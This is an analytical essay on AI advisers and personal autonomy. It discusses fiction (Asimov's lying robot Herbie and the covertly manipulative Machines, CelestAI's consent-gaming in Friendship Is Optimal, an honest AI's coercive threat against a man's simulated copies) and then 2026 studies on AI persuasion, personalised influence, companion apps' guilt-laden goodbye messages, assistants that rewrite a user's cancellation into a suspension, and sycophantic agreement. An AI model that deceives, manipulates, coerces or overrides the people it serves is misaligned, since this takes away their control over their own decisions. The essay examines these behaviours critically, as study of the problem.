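It would be very hard to establish that a real AI adviser never lies or that it predicts people perfectly. A writer can make both true of an adviser in a story, and readers can then ask whether a choice made on its advice would be the person's own. In several well-known stories of this kind, the choice is also irreversible.

### A robot that lies to spare feelings

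In Isaac Asimov's *Liar!* (1941), a manufacturing fault leaves a robot, Herbie, able to read minds. Like Asimov's other robots, Herbie must obey the First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The robopsychologist Susan Calvin is secretly in love with a younger colleague, Milton Ashe. Herbie tells her that Ashe loves her too, and that the woman who once visited him was only his cousin. Calvin begins to wear make-up and lets herself hope. Then Ashe tells her that he is getting married.

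Herbie has also falsely told an ambitious mathematician that the director has resigned and that he will get the job. Calvin works out that Herbie counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear.

These lies are easy to expose. Calvin can't read Ashe's mind, but she could have asked him about his cousin, and the mathematician only has to speak to the director. An adviser that lied to spare Mara's feelings would be much harder to catch, because nobody she could ask knows for certain whether the operation would help her.

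Part of Herbie's mistake is that it responds to the distress it can prevent at once, even though Calvin suffers far more when she learns the truth than she would have from an honest answer at the start. A developer could produce the same fault by rewarding an adviser for how satisfied patients are right after a conversation. Asking patients a year later would help, but not with those who never learn that the advice was dishonest.

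Herbie can't obey the First Law even by keeping quiet. The scientists want to know what went wrong when they built it. Calvin points out that hearing the answer from a machine would hurt their pride, but that not hearing it would hurt them too. Herbie can't avoid both harms, and its mind breaks down.

### Machines that nobody can check

Asimov returned to the First Law on a larger scale in *The Evitable Conflict* (1950). Four computers, the Machines, advise the people who run the world economy, and war and unemployment have disappeared. Managers may ignore the advice, but nobody can check the reasoning behind it. Mathematicians designed a computer, used it to help design a more complicated one, and arrived at the Machines after ten such steps.

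Small things then start to go wrong. A steel company produces too much, and a canal falls behind schedule. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, asks for an explanation, and the Machine answers that there is none to give. He suspects the Society for Humanity, whose members dislike the Machines and might be disobeying them to discredit them.

Calvin tells him that this wouldn't work, because the Machines treat each act of disobedience as new data and adjust their later advice. She thinks the errors are deliberate. The Machines protect humanity as a whole and have concluded that humanity needs them, so they arrange small losses that remove their opponents from their positions. They don't explain this because the explanation might do harm.

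If Calvin is right, the Machines' honesty is doubtful. A manager who asks how much steel to make gets a figure chosen partly to move somebody out of a job. The answer need not contain a false statement, but he will take the figure as advice about steel, and the Machine presumably intends him to.

Each manager still makes up his own mind, so by most theories of autonomy there would be nothing wrong with his decision. But people have lost any collective say in where the economy is going, since the Machines have already allowed for whatever a rebellious manager does. Byerley is horrified. Calvin replies that humanity never had much say, because it was always at the mercy of economic and social forces it didn't understand. But those forces were not trying to keep anybody out of power, and people could at least study them and argue about them openly.

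Another problem with Calvin's theory is that it fits any outcome. People who believe it credit the Machines' wisdom when the advice works and assume a hidden reason when it fails, so they can't learn anything from an adviser's track record. The Machines could have helped by depositing a sealed note before each deliberate error, for people to open years later.

### An AI that has to ask first

In *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a novella by the pseudonymous writer Iceman based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*, a programmer called Hanna builds an AI called CelestAI to run an online game. She gives it the goal of satisfying human values "through friendship and ponies". CelestAI concludes that it can do this best for people who live inside the game, so it invents uploading, which destroys a person's body and continues the mind as a computer program, in the form of a pony. It may not coerce people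 or upload them without their consent.

According to the fan-written TV Tropes page on *Friendship is Optimal*, the consent required for uploading doesn't have to be informed, and saying the right words is enough. Lars, a businessman who has made a lot of money from the game, drinks one virtual beer at one of CelestAI's centres. He gets surprisingly drunk, perhaps because CelestAI has put far more alcohol into his blood than one beer contains, and he agrees to upload.

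Lars then spends an unhappy month as a pony. CelestAI could alter his mind so that he enjoyed it, but only if he asked. When he learns this, he demands to know why it didn't arrange things so that he would want the change. He then realises that CelestAI had arranged the miserable month for that purpose.

CelestAI rarely lies outright, because lying might make people stop trusting it. Instead, it leaves things out and relies on the exact wording of its promises. Much of this is still dishonest in the sense used here, because it is meant to lead people to false conclusions. A lonely student called David agrees to upload after CelestAI tells him that most attractive women at college chase a minority of the men. It is unclear in the story whether this is true.

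Even if CelestAI told everybody the whole truth and served no alcohol, it would still have two ways to get agreement from people who don't want to go.

TV Tropes points out that CelestAI will keep asking however often someone refuses, and that it counts a yes spoken in anger or frustration. A single yes is irreversible, even after thousands of refusals. If a person has one chance in a thousand of snapping on any given day, and CelestAI asks daily, the chance that she will have said yes within ten years is about 97%.

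The AI could also wait for life to get worse for people who refuse to upload. In the story, people with necessary but unpleasant jobs leave, and the world gets worse for those who stay. Suppose ten people rate life in the world at 100 points, and each departure lowers that by 10 for everyone who remains. They rate life as an upload at 101, 91, 81 and so on down to 11, respectively. The first person gains a point by leaving. The world is now worth 90, so the second leaves too, and so on until the last person leaves a world worth 10 for an upload worth 11. Nine of the ten end up worse off than before anyone left, and the last has lost 89 points. Yet nobody misled them, and each chose the better option available at the time.

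Lars complains that arranging circumstances like this amounts to coercion, and CelestAI answers that it isn't coercion as its programming defines it. It isn't coercion on the usual definition either, because nobody has made a threat. The same thing happens without any plan when families move out of a village until the school has to close. But the villagers have lost an option that most of them preferred, and none of them could have kept it by refusing to move. A collective decision might protect such an option where individual consent can't, but it could harm those with the best reasons to upload, since many of the first people to do so in the story are dying.

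The rule does constrain CelestAI to some degree. One man refuses to the end, and it has to let him die before it turns the Earth into computer hardware.

### An honest threat

A dialogue posted on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, imagines an AI with stricter rules than CelestAI's. The AI can't tell even a white lie, it obeys direct orders, and it can't touch anyone in the real world without explicit permission. It offers to upload a man called B.

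B hesitates when he hears that the process would destroy his brain. The AI offers to scan him instead, and a week later it shows him his copy living happily in a simulation. Then it says it will kill the original B, because the copy could use the atoms in his body to run for much longer. B refuses. The AI accepts that it can't touch him, but mentions that his neighbour has killed his own wife for the benefit of their copies. B orders it to stop trying to persuade him. It obeys, then asks whether it may make a prediction.

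B lets it. The AI says that a second before his order, another AI came into existence inside the simulation. The first AI predicts that if B refuses to die, the other AI has built a place where B's copies can be hurt, and that if he agrees, it has not. It adds that all the copies gave in.

Every rule has held, and the result is plainly coercion. The AI's honesty even makes the threat more effective, since B could have dismissed it as a bluff if it had come from a liar. The AI explains that it is maximising expected happiness. Let q be the probability that B gives in, G the happiness that his atoms would then produce, and L the suffering of his copies if he does not. Compared with doing nothing, the threat is worth making if

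q × G > (1 − q) × L.

If L is nine times G, q has to be above 90%. Threatening B would normally be a reckless gamble, but the AI has scanned his brain and seen what his copies do. If B were the sort of person who never gives in, q would be zero and the AI would gain nothing by threatening him.

B has one complaint about the AI's honesty. It could predict how he would react, yet it scanned him without warning him that it would later want his body. If it kept quiet to make him think he was safe, it deceived him without lying. A warning would have let B refuse the scan, and without a copy the AI would have had nothing to threaten. But someone who accepted the scan after a full warning could still face the same threat.

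The dialogue's author thinks the underlying problem is that B's wishes conflict. The earlier B signed up for uploading, the copy begs for the atoms, and the B in the room wants to live. The AI can claim to serve B whichever version it obeys. The author suggests a few ways to avoid this, such as not regarding simulations as oneself, or not letting anything simulate one's brain.

### Readers who would accept

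TV Tropes reports that some readers took *Friendship Is Optimal* for wish-fulfilment and needed to be told that it was horror. *MLP*, an essay about the My Little Pony cartoon and its fan fiction, found readers fairly evenly split over whether the story's world was a utopia or a dystopia. According to the essay, a typical reaction was that this world "would be hell, but it's better than our world today".

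Many of those who accept the outcome do so because they think the alternatives are worse. One reader on LessWrong would choose CelestAI's world over the present one because it sacrifices comparatively few of the things he values. Another thinks that people will build very powerful AI whatever anyone does, and that most of the other results would be far worse. A blog post, also titled *Friendship is Optimal*, calls humanity absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who might experiment with such machines, though its writer would want "rather tighter consent rules". The essay *varieties of doom* says that people who live beside a machine that does everything better than they do might feel useless and be left alone. It credits the story with solving this problem by having CelestAI build a social world around each upload.

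These are reasons to think the uploads have good lives, but they don't show that Lars chose his. A reader could be glad of the result and still think CelestAI had no right to bring it about. Lars's later contentment is weak evidence, because CelestAI altered his mind to produce it. The comparisons also tend to leave out the intelligent aliens whom CelestAI destroys because they don't meet its definition of a human.

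Other readers disagree about whether a person survives being uploaded. One compares destroying a brain and starting a copy to falling asleep and waking up. Another answers that it would be like falling asleep and never waking, while somebody else wakes up with your memories. A third imagines a simulation that deletes and recreates everybody at midnight. In this example, you drink heavily one evening because you expect only your copy to suffer, and you have a terrible hangover the next day.

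The hangover doesn't show whether the copy is the same person, because a copy would remember the drinking and feel ill either way. Nobody can find out by asking people who have already uploaded, because they would all sincerely say they had survived, whether or not they had. Mara can at least learn something from patients who had her operation, since some of them will say it didn't work.

### Advice that is always right

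CelestAI and the AI in the dialogue both want something from the people they advise. *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott Alexander, 2012), a very short story now known as *The Whispering Earring*, describes an adviser that doesn't seem to want anything from them. The earring whispers advice to its wearer, always beginning "Better for you if you...", and it is always right. It has no goals of its own to promote. If its wearer would be happiest doing her work badly and spending the rest of the day in bed, it recommends that.

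In "The Whispering Earring", the earring's first advice is always "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it. At first it speaks only about major decisions. Later it recommends bedtimes and breakfasts, and finally it instructs individual muscles in a language of hisses and clicks, and the wearer comes to follow these instructions by reflex. The wearer usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large and happy family.

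The wearers in Alexander's story can check almost everything a novice could hope to check. A book records the lives of 274 of them, and none regretted following the earring's advice. The sage Kadmi Rachumion learns from the priests who prepare the dead that the wearers' neocortexes, the parts of the brain most involved in thinking, had wasted away, while the parts that control reflexes had grown. He wears the earring for two hours, questions it, takes it off and recommends locking it away where nobody can reach it.

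On the usual reading, the wearer has lost herself. Her body carries out an excellent plan, but she no longer decides anything. The loss is irreversible, but it happens over thousands of small steps, and after the first warning she never faces it as a decision. At first she considers each suggestion, has every reason to trust it and follows it willingly, so nearly all her early choices would pass under a theory that assesses choices one by one. By the time she is following clicks, she is no longer making choices that could be assessed.

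An oddity in the records supports this reading. The records also say that nobody ever disobeyed the earring without regretting it, but everybody who kept it on had disobeyed its first suggestion. If that is literally true, all 274 must have regretted keeping the earring, although nothing in their prosperous lives suggests it. Perhaps the records leave out the first suggestion, or perhaps wearers soon lose the ability to regret anything that large.

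### Whether the wearer survives in the earring

Some readers never accepted that the wearer loses anything important. One commenter asked who cares *who* is living such a life, as long as somebody is. Alexander replied by asking whether the commenter would swallow a parasitic worm that would eat their brain, take over their goals and then live much the same life as theirs, only better.

In 2026 a defender of the earring worked out a fuller answer, also on LessWrong. The argument runs roughly as follows:

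1. The wearer goes on living a coherent life, with her family, her tastes and her goals.
2. Her neocortex has wasted away, so it can't be storing her memories and personality or doing her thinking.
3. The earring must therefore be doing it.
4. What matters in survival is psychological continuity, as the philosopher Derek Parfit argued, and it makes no difference what carries it.
5. So the wearer survives, with the earring as part of her mind.

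The defender reads the first warning as something like informed consent. On this reading, the earring knows that many people would regard the process as death, so it tells them to take it off and serves them faithfully if they don't. The defender also guesses that it might say nothing to somebody who shared Parfit's view. The story doesn't support this guess, since Kadmi Rachumion finds that every wearer heard the warning.

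The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because the story says that wearers are successful and loved, but not that they keep their old personalities. If a different personality would make a wearer happier, the earring has good reason to steer her towards it, and she might not notice the change once it controls her muscles.

Critics concentrated on the step to the conclusion, objecting that the earring does something better than what the wearer would have done. One critic remarked that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a computer's moves, he would win more games but play less chess. Another didn't think something counts as an upload of you if it achieves your goals better than you do. A reader commenting on the original story had already mentioned Greg Egan's stories about a jewel that learns to predict everything a person's brain will do and then replaces it. Someone who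 accepts Parfit's view has a much stronger case for saying that a person survives in the jewel than in the earring, because the jewel reproduces her own way of deciding, including her mistakes.

The defender replied that medication for attention deficit disorder also improves his decisions, but he doesn't think it makes him somebody else, and he still regards the results as his own when it wears off. This shows that better decisions can be fully one's own. But the medication helps him weigh his options and act on his conclusion, whereas the earring gives its wearer the conclusion. If she never weighs anything, it is hard to see what connects the improved decisions to her, except that she benefits from them.

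A further objection is that a detailed model of someone may not be enough to keep her alive. A scientist who could predict everything an ant does would not have an ant living inside him. The defender would say that a sufficiently detailed model is different, because it would do everything the original mind did. That may be true, but nothing in the story requires the earring to contain such a model. It might only need to know what would make the wearer happy.

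### Handing over a whole life

If we leave aside whether the wearer survives, the 2026 defence makes a reasonable case for handing over one's decisions to an adviser this good. Nobody consciously works out how to move each muscle when pronouncing a word, and nobody feels less free for leaving that to other parts of the brain. People are also glad to be rid of many kinds of effort. For example, someone who recovers from paralysis doesn't miss the struggle to move.

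The strongest objection is that some goals include the effort of reaching them. One of Alexander's readers imagined wanting to be a successful scientist, where success means mastering the subject. The reader was sure the earring could still give useful advice, and doubted that such advice would be a problem if the wearer got the mental exercise she wanted. But step-by-step instructions would not give her that mastery, any more than they would let her solve a puzzle for herself. To respect such goals, an adviser would have to withhold much of the information it could give. The earring's advice covers only what will make the wearer happiest, and she may care about some things more than happiness.

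Delegation can also make itself hard to reverse. Suppose Mara decides well 80% of the time on her own and 90% of the time with an adviser. After years of relying on it she is out of practice, and without it she now gets only 60% right. If the adviser is available for a share a of her decisions, she does at least as well as before when

0.9a + 0.6(1 − a) ≥ 0.8,

which means that a must be at least two thirds. The earring is always available, so its wearers don't face this problem. An ordinary company might close, raise its prices or replace the adviser with a worse one, and by then Mara could hardly afford to leave.

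One reader proposed wearing the earring for only a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month if it recommended something without a plausible rationale. This would keep the wearer in practice at making decisions, but it would deprive her of the most valuable advice, which depends on things she can't follow. An adviser could also avoid removal by offering plausible rationales. Another reader asked whether wearers learn faster with the earring or stop learning. That seems the right question to ask about any adviser, and Mara could test it by deciding some smaller matters alone and comparing the results over time.

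A third reader thought that the atrophied brains made the earring too easy to reject, and invented a more tempting device called "Consequence Glasses". These change how things look according to where they lead, so that swindlers look like swindlers and salad tastes amazing. A dial runs from 0 (normal sight) to 1. At 0.1, the glasses only weaken the tricks that the wearer is most vulnerable to. Higher settings push her towards particular choices, but she still feels that she is deciding based on what she sees. No setting clearly separates help from control. The wearer sets the dial herself, but each adjustment changes how the next one will look to her.

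None of this counts much against relying on an adviser for one operation. Mara wouldn't lose her judgement by borrowing somebody else's once.

### A perfectly rational friend

The adviser in Stanisław Lem's *Automatthew's Friend* (1964) is rational, loyal and kind, but unlike the earring, it can be wrong. Automatthew, a robot, buys this tiny, indestructible companion to sit in his ear and advise him on a voyage. After a shipwreck leaves them on a barren island, the companion calculates that nobody will come and calmly advises Automatthew to end his life, to spare him pointless suffering. Automatthew is furious, and a ship eventually rescues him.

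The companion is honest and gives its reasons openly. Automatthew's choice is free, because he listens and refuses. So an honest adviser can leave a person free and still recommend something disastrous. The rescue alone doesn't prove that the advice was bad, since it may have been very unlikely. But the companion was sure of its estimate on little evidence, and it recommended the one course that would make any error permanent. If Automatthew waited, he could still benefit from whatever the companion had overlooked. The companion also risked nothing, because it would survive either way.

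Mara's case is less extreme, but she should raise the same points with her adviser. If she can postpone the operation with little downside, a 60% chance that it would help may be a reason to wait for another scan rather than accept today.

### What fiction can establish

A story can refute a claim that some condition is sufficient. For example, B's case is a counterexample to the claim that a choice is free whenever the adviser has said nothing false. No such AI exists, but the case only has to be possible, and our judgement about it has to be sound.

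That judgement may depend on the wrong details. Another of Alexander's readers complained that the shrunken brains were an unsubtle signal to disapprove. We can check by changing one detail at a time. If the wearers' brains stayed healthy but they still followed every click, many readers would probably still object, so the brain damage can't be their only reason. If the earring advised only on major decisions, far fewer would object. A later story set in the same world, *the diamond earrings*, changes how reliable the advice is. Its diamonds are often right and often wrong, and the crowd is terrified of the people who wear them.

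Stories are almost no evidence of how likely such advisers are. An adviser that works well and lets people get on with their lives makes a dull plot, so writers mostly describe advisers that don't. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), Iceman wrote that the AI systems of the time looked nothing like CelestAI, an AI in his story, because they predicted the next word and had no part that generated plans and compared them. He also wrote that GPT-4 could give a good account of what people want, whereas another AI in the story had drawn an extremely stupid conclusion from pictures of smiling people.

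His first point is weaker now because developers have since trained models with rewards for completing long tasks, which requires something closer to planning. His second is still a good reason to doubt that an adviser would misunderstand people that crudely, but it is less reassuring about CelestAI, which understood Lars perfectly well.

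## What experiments and usage data show about AI advice

A story can describe how an AI adviser might affect someone's choices, but we need evidence about real people to know what today's systems do. Some researchers run experiments in which an AI system tries to change people's minds, and others analyse people's everyday conversations with AI systems. Unlike the lie detectors discussed earlier, which test the model, these researchers study whether the people it talks to change their decisions, whether they notice, and whether they regret it.

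### AI against expert persuaders

Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. More recent results suggest that it can be considerably more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

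| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The expert debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still did worse than the AI by a statistically significant margin. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

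The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A surgeon who disagreed with Mara's AI adviser would face the same disadvantage if they both argued in writing.

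In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is reassuring for political opinions, which people can revise, but it would not help Mara if she had the operation the week after the conversation.

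We can't infer from these results how easily an AI could talk Mara into surgery. The scale measures agreement with a policy, so a shift of 13 points doesn't mean an AI could raise her estimate of success from 30% to 43%. She also has far more at stake than £1, and she can discuss the decision with people she already trusts, whereas the persuaders in the experiments were all strangers. But the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue, and Mara knows very little about surgery.

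### True and false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues did not find a simple relationship between how persuasive an AI was and whether it made things up. Some of the AI models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. This suggests that persuasiveness alone is not a reason to suspect an AI adviser of making things up.

But accuracy made little difference to persuasion, as accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. The number of factual claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that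 were inaccurate.

The fact-checking measured truthfulness rather than honesty, because a false claim could be a lie or a mistake. Either way, the result is discouraging for somebody in Mara's position. It suggests that she can't rely on her sense of being lied to, and that being wrong does little to make an adviser less persuasive.

The implications for freedom depend on why a large number of claims is persuasive, which the experiments don't settle. Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible explanations. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people might treat the list's length as a sign that the case is strong. If either of the first two is right, participants were responding to the content, even if some of it was false. If the third is right, an adviser could persuade Mara with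 twenty weak points that she never really considers.

### Advice that uses personal details

The AI in those experiments persuaded people mainly by giving them information. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) kept the evidence and the recommendation the same and varied how the AI connected them to the person. They asked 240 participants to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The participants saw real market data and an argument for and against each company, talked to an AI, and then ranked the companies again. No ranking was objectively correct.

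Before each conversation, the researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings to defend. For half the participants, the AI also received personal details such as their age, job, income and values, and had to connect every reply to at least one fact about their lives. It might tell someone that "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". For another half, chosen independently of the first, the AI matched its writing style to the participant's personality.

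Matching the style had no reliable effect on decisions. When the AI used personal details, 59.2% of participants (71 of 120) changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% (42 of 120) when it did not. Using personal details also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking.

The researchers detected no difference in how participants rated the AI's intelligence, likeability or trustworthiness, the quality and correctness of its advice, or their willingness to use it again. Participants whose first ranking was further from the AI's moved more towards the AI's ranking, even though they judged its advice less correct. A clinic that monitored only patient satisfaction could therefore miss a large change in what patients decide.

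Participants who received the personalised arguments reported feeling more influenced, so the influence was not entirely hidden, but noticing it did not stop it from working. The AI reminded all participants from time to time that the decision was theirs, and it was not allowed to ask them to change their ranking. Such reminders may be sincere, but an AI can give them and still influence people strongly. Rahman and colleagues did not ask whether participants felt that their final ranking was their own, so we don't know how many felt both influenced and free.

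Connecting advice to someone's life is often good, and a surgeon should mention Mara's job if the operation would keep her from doing it. In this experiment, though, the AI had to use the participant's details to support whichever ranking it was given, so it could have used the same age and income to argue for any of the six conclusions. The AI also presented the ranking as its own judgement, which misled participants about where the advice came from. An adviser that a clinic has told to recommend surgery could use Mara's fear of losing her independence in the same way.

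Everybody in the experiment talked to an AI, so we can't tell how many of the 35% would have changed their ranking anyway after thinking longer. Participants were ranking companies that the researchers presented as fictional, and might have been more careful with their own savings. Several rankings were also defensible, so a changed ranking was not necessarily worse.

### Which advisers people choose

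People might protect themselves by choosing advisers that share their values. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 2026) studied how 121 participants chose between AI advisers. The "wrong reasons" in the title are reasons based on values that matter less to the user, not dishonest reasons.

Participants first filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. Suppose somebody's answers indicated that she valued caring for others more than achievement. Park and colleagues took this to favour going to the party, and showed her three advisers:

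- one recommended the party because being there shows that she cares about her friend;
- one recommended the party because it would strengthen her reputation;
- one recommended staying at home, because caring for her friend also means not overextending herself.

Participants chose the third kind of adviser 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may appreciate an alternative view that starts from their own values. If so, people don't always want an adviser that flatters them by agreeing with them.

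However, the 40% may include many people who simply agreed with the third adviser. The questionnaire measured what participants valued in general, not what they would do in each dilemma. Somebody who cares a lot about her friends may still want to stay at home that evening, and only one of the three advisers recommended that. Those who wanted to go to the party had to divide their choices between the other two. In total, participants chose an adviser that recommended the supposedly favoured option 60% of the time.

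The participants were more cautious about giving up control. When they considered new tasks, they declined to consult any of the advisers 12% of the time, to let one draft a message 27% of the time, and to let one act for them 38% of the time. Participants considered consulting and acting for the same six situations, but the drafting tasks were different. Their preference for the third adviser also disappeared. These choices were hypothetical, and people may delegate more in practice than they think they would.

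### Messages that keep people talking

Advice is harder to decline if the adviser objects when somebody tries to leave. Companion apps offer AI characters for friendship, romance or emotional support, and many earn more when people use them for longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond when users say goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange a few messages with a character, then say it was leaving. Of 1,200 farewells, 43% got a reply that used one of six emotional tactics, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One example is "You're leaving already?"

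They then tried these tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry at the message, not because they were enjoying themselves. Their anger suggests that some of the extra messages were complaints.

The tactics also made participants more likely to see the app as manipulative and to say they would stop using it. So people can recognise an attempt to manipulate them and still respond to it for a while, which is evidence that manipulation need not be hidden to work. The result also suggests that obvious pressure is a poor long-term strategy for an adviser. The figure of 14 times is the largest effect, not the average, and it represents a few more minutes of conversation. De Freitas and colleagues did not test whether similar messages could get someone to agree to anything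 important.

If Mara said "I need more time to think" and her adviser replied "Before you go, there's one more thing about your scan", she might well keep reading. The reply would be honest if there was something more to tell her, but it would still be pressure if the adviser had held the information back until she tried to leave.

### When the adviser holds on to an earlier decision

An AI system can also interfere with a choice after the user has made it. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) studied assistants that use what they have learned about a user to override the user's latest instruction. Yang calls this "relational schema lock-in", where the schema is the assistant's accumulated picture of the user.

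Yang first collected 118 public reports by users of AI assistants and companion apps. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and said it was a final attempt. The assistant listed the earlier "final" attempts, called the request procrastination and refused. Some role-playing systems rewrote a user's decision, so that a character who had decided to leave stayed instead. Since Yang searched for complaints of this kind, the reports don't show how common the problem is. He then reproduced the conflict with six models. They generally kept to the position they had formed earlier in the conversation, but it affected how only some of them carried out the new instruction.

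The last experiment, with 360 participants, compared two ways an assistant might resist. When it openly objected, fewer people completed the task, but what they sent matched their instruction. When it wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead of the cancellation they had requested, nearly as many people as usual sent a letter, and 75.0% sent the assistant's version.

Only 11 of those who sent the suspension letter still said they wanted to cancel, so the 75% doesn't mean that three quarters of people acted against their will. The others may have read the letter and decided that a suspension was better, as people often change their minds after good advice. The 11 are a small group, but their actions clearly failed to express their decisions. Theories of autonomy that cover only how people decide would miss this problem, because it may have arisen only when the assistant carried out the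 decision.

Suppose Mara accepts the operation, thinks about it for another week and asks her adviser to cancel. If the adviser had learned to see her as an anxious person who later regrets hesitating, it might write to the hospital to postpone the operation instead. Whether this was dishonest would depend on whether it told her. Either way, she would lose control over the decision unless she noticed and corrected the letter. An adviser that openly argued with her would be more annoying, but she would know that she still had to cancel.

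### Conversations outside the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers create the situation they study, so the results don't show how often it occurs. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did this research at Anthropic.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. Following advice does not count as disempowerment by itself, and losing a skill counts only if she needs it to see her situation accurately and act on her values. Because the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment,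 which they divided into three kinds.

| Potential for | What happens in the conversation | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could leave the user with false beliefs | It confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements over to the AI | The user says she trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values | She does so for many decisions in different parts of her life |

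To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations. A small Claude model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as routine technical work, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of distortion. Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common severe rating, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for the other two kinds were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. At these rates, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

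Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software. In the reality distortion cases, the AI often agreed enthusiastically with something the user already believed, for example that colleagues were conspiring against them, and rarely invented facts. Users usually asked for the AI's agreement and then built on it.

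The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that seemed to go against their values. Many of these users had sent a message the AI wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret taking advice may never go back and tell the AI.

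The exact percentages are uncertain. In a test against human ratings, over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human one, but this counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as a success. Small errors also matter a lot because severe cases are so rare. The reported rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier had wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those would be mistakes. The data also come from one company's product, and the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they would miss somebody who became dependent over many short ones.

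The study's most important limit on the question of honesty is that its definition of disempowerment includes false beliefs whether they came from a lie, flattery or an honest mistake. The study can therefore show that some users ended up badly misinformed, but not that Claude said anything it internally represented as false.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds of distortion. Developers therefore might not get the complaints that would lead them to fix the problem.

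Ratings fell only when users recognised that something had gone wrong. Conversations in which someone had apparently acted against their own values were rated below average, as expected if these users were expressing regret. Conversations in which someone had apparently adopted a false belief were rated above average. Most of these users still held the belief, so they had no reason to give a low rating.

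Rahman and colleagues found something similar using very different evidence. People in their investment experiment moved towards the AI without rating it any higher or lower, while some people in these conversations were misled and still rated it well. In both cases, a developer who relied on users' opinions would not have learned how the advice affected users' decisions.

The ratings could also mislead a developer who used them for training. Sharma and colleagues partly tested this with a preference model, a program that predicts which responses people will prefer and that developers use to score answers during training. On 360 prompts written to draw disempowering answers from Claude, choosing the responses that the preference model scored highest neither increased nor reduced disempowerment much.

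Users may give high ratings for reasons other than wanting to be misled. People who talk to an AI about a painful relationship may be grateful for the attention, whatever it advises. The researchers couldn't compare these ratings with the ones the same people would have given a better answer. Some people may also sincerely want to hand over a decision, which is not obviously a mistake if the adviser is good.

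### From changed decisions to judgements about freedom

These studies mostly measure observable things, such as a changed ranking, a donation, a letter or an expression of regret. None measures whether a choice was autonomous, and it isn't clear that researchers could measure that without first choosing a theory of autonomy.

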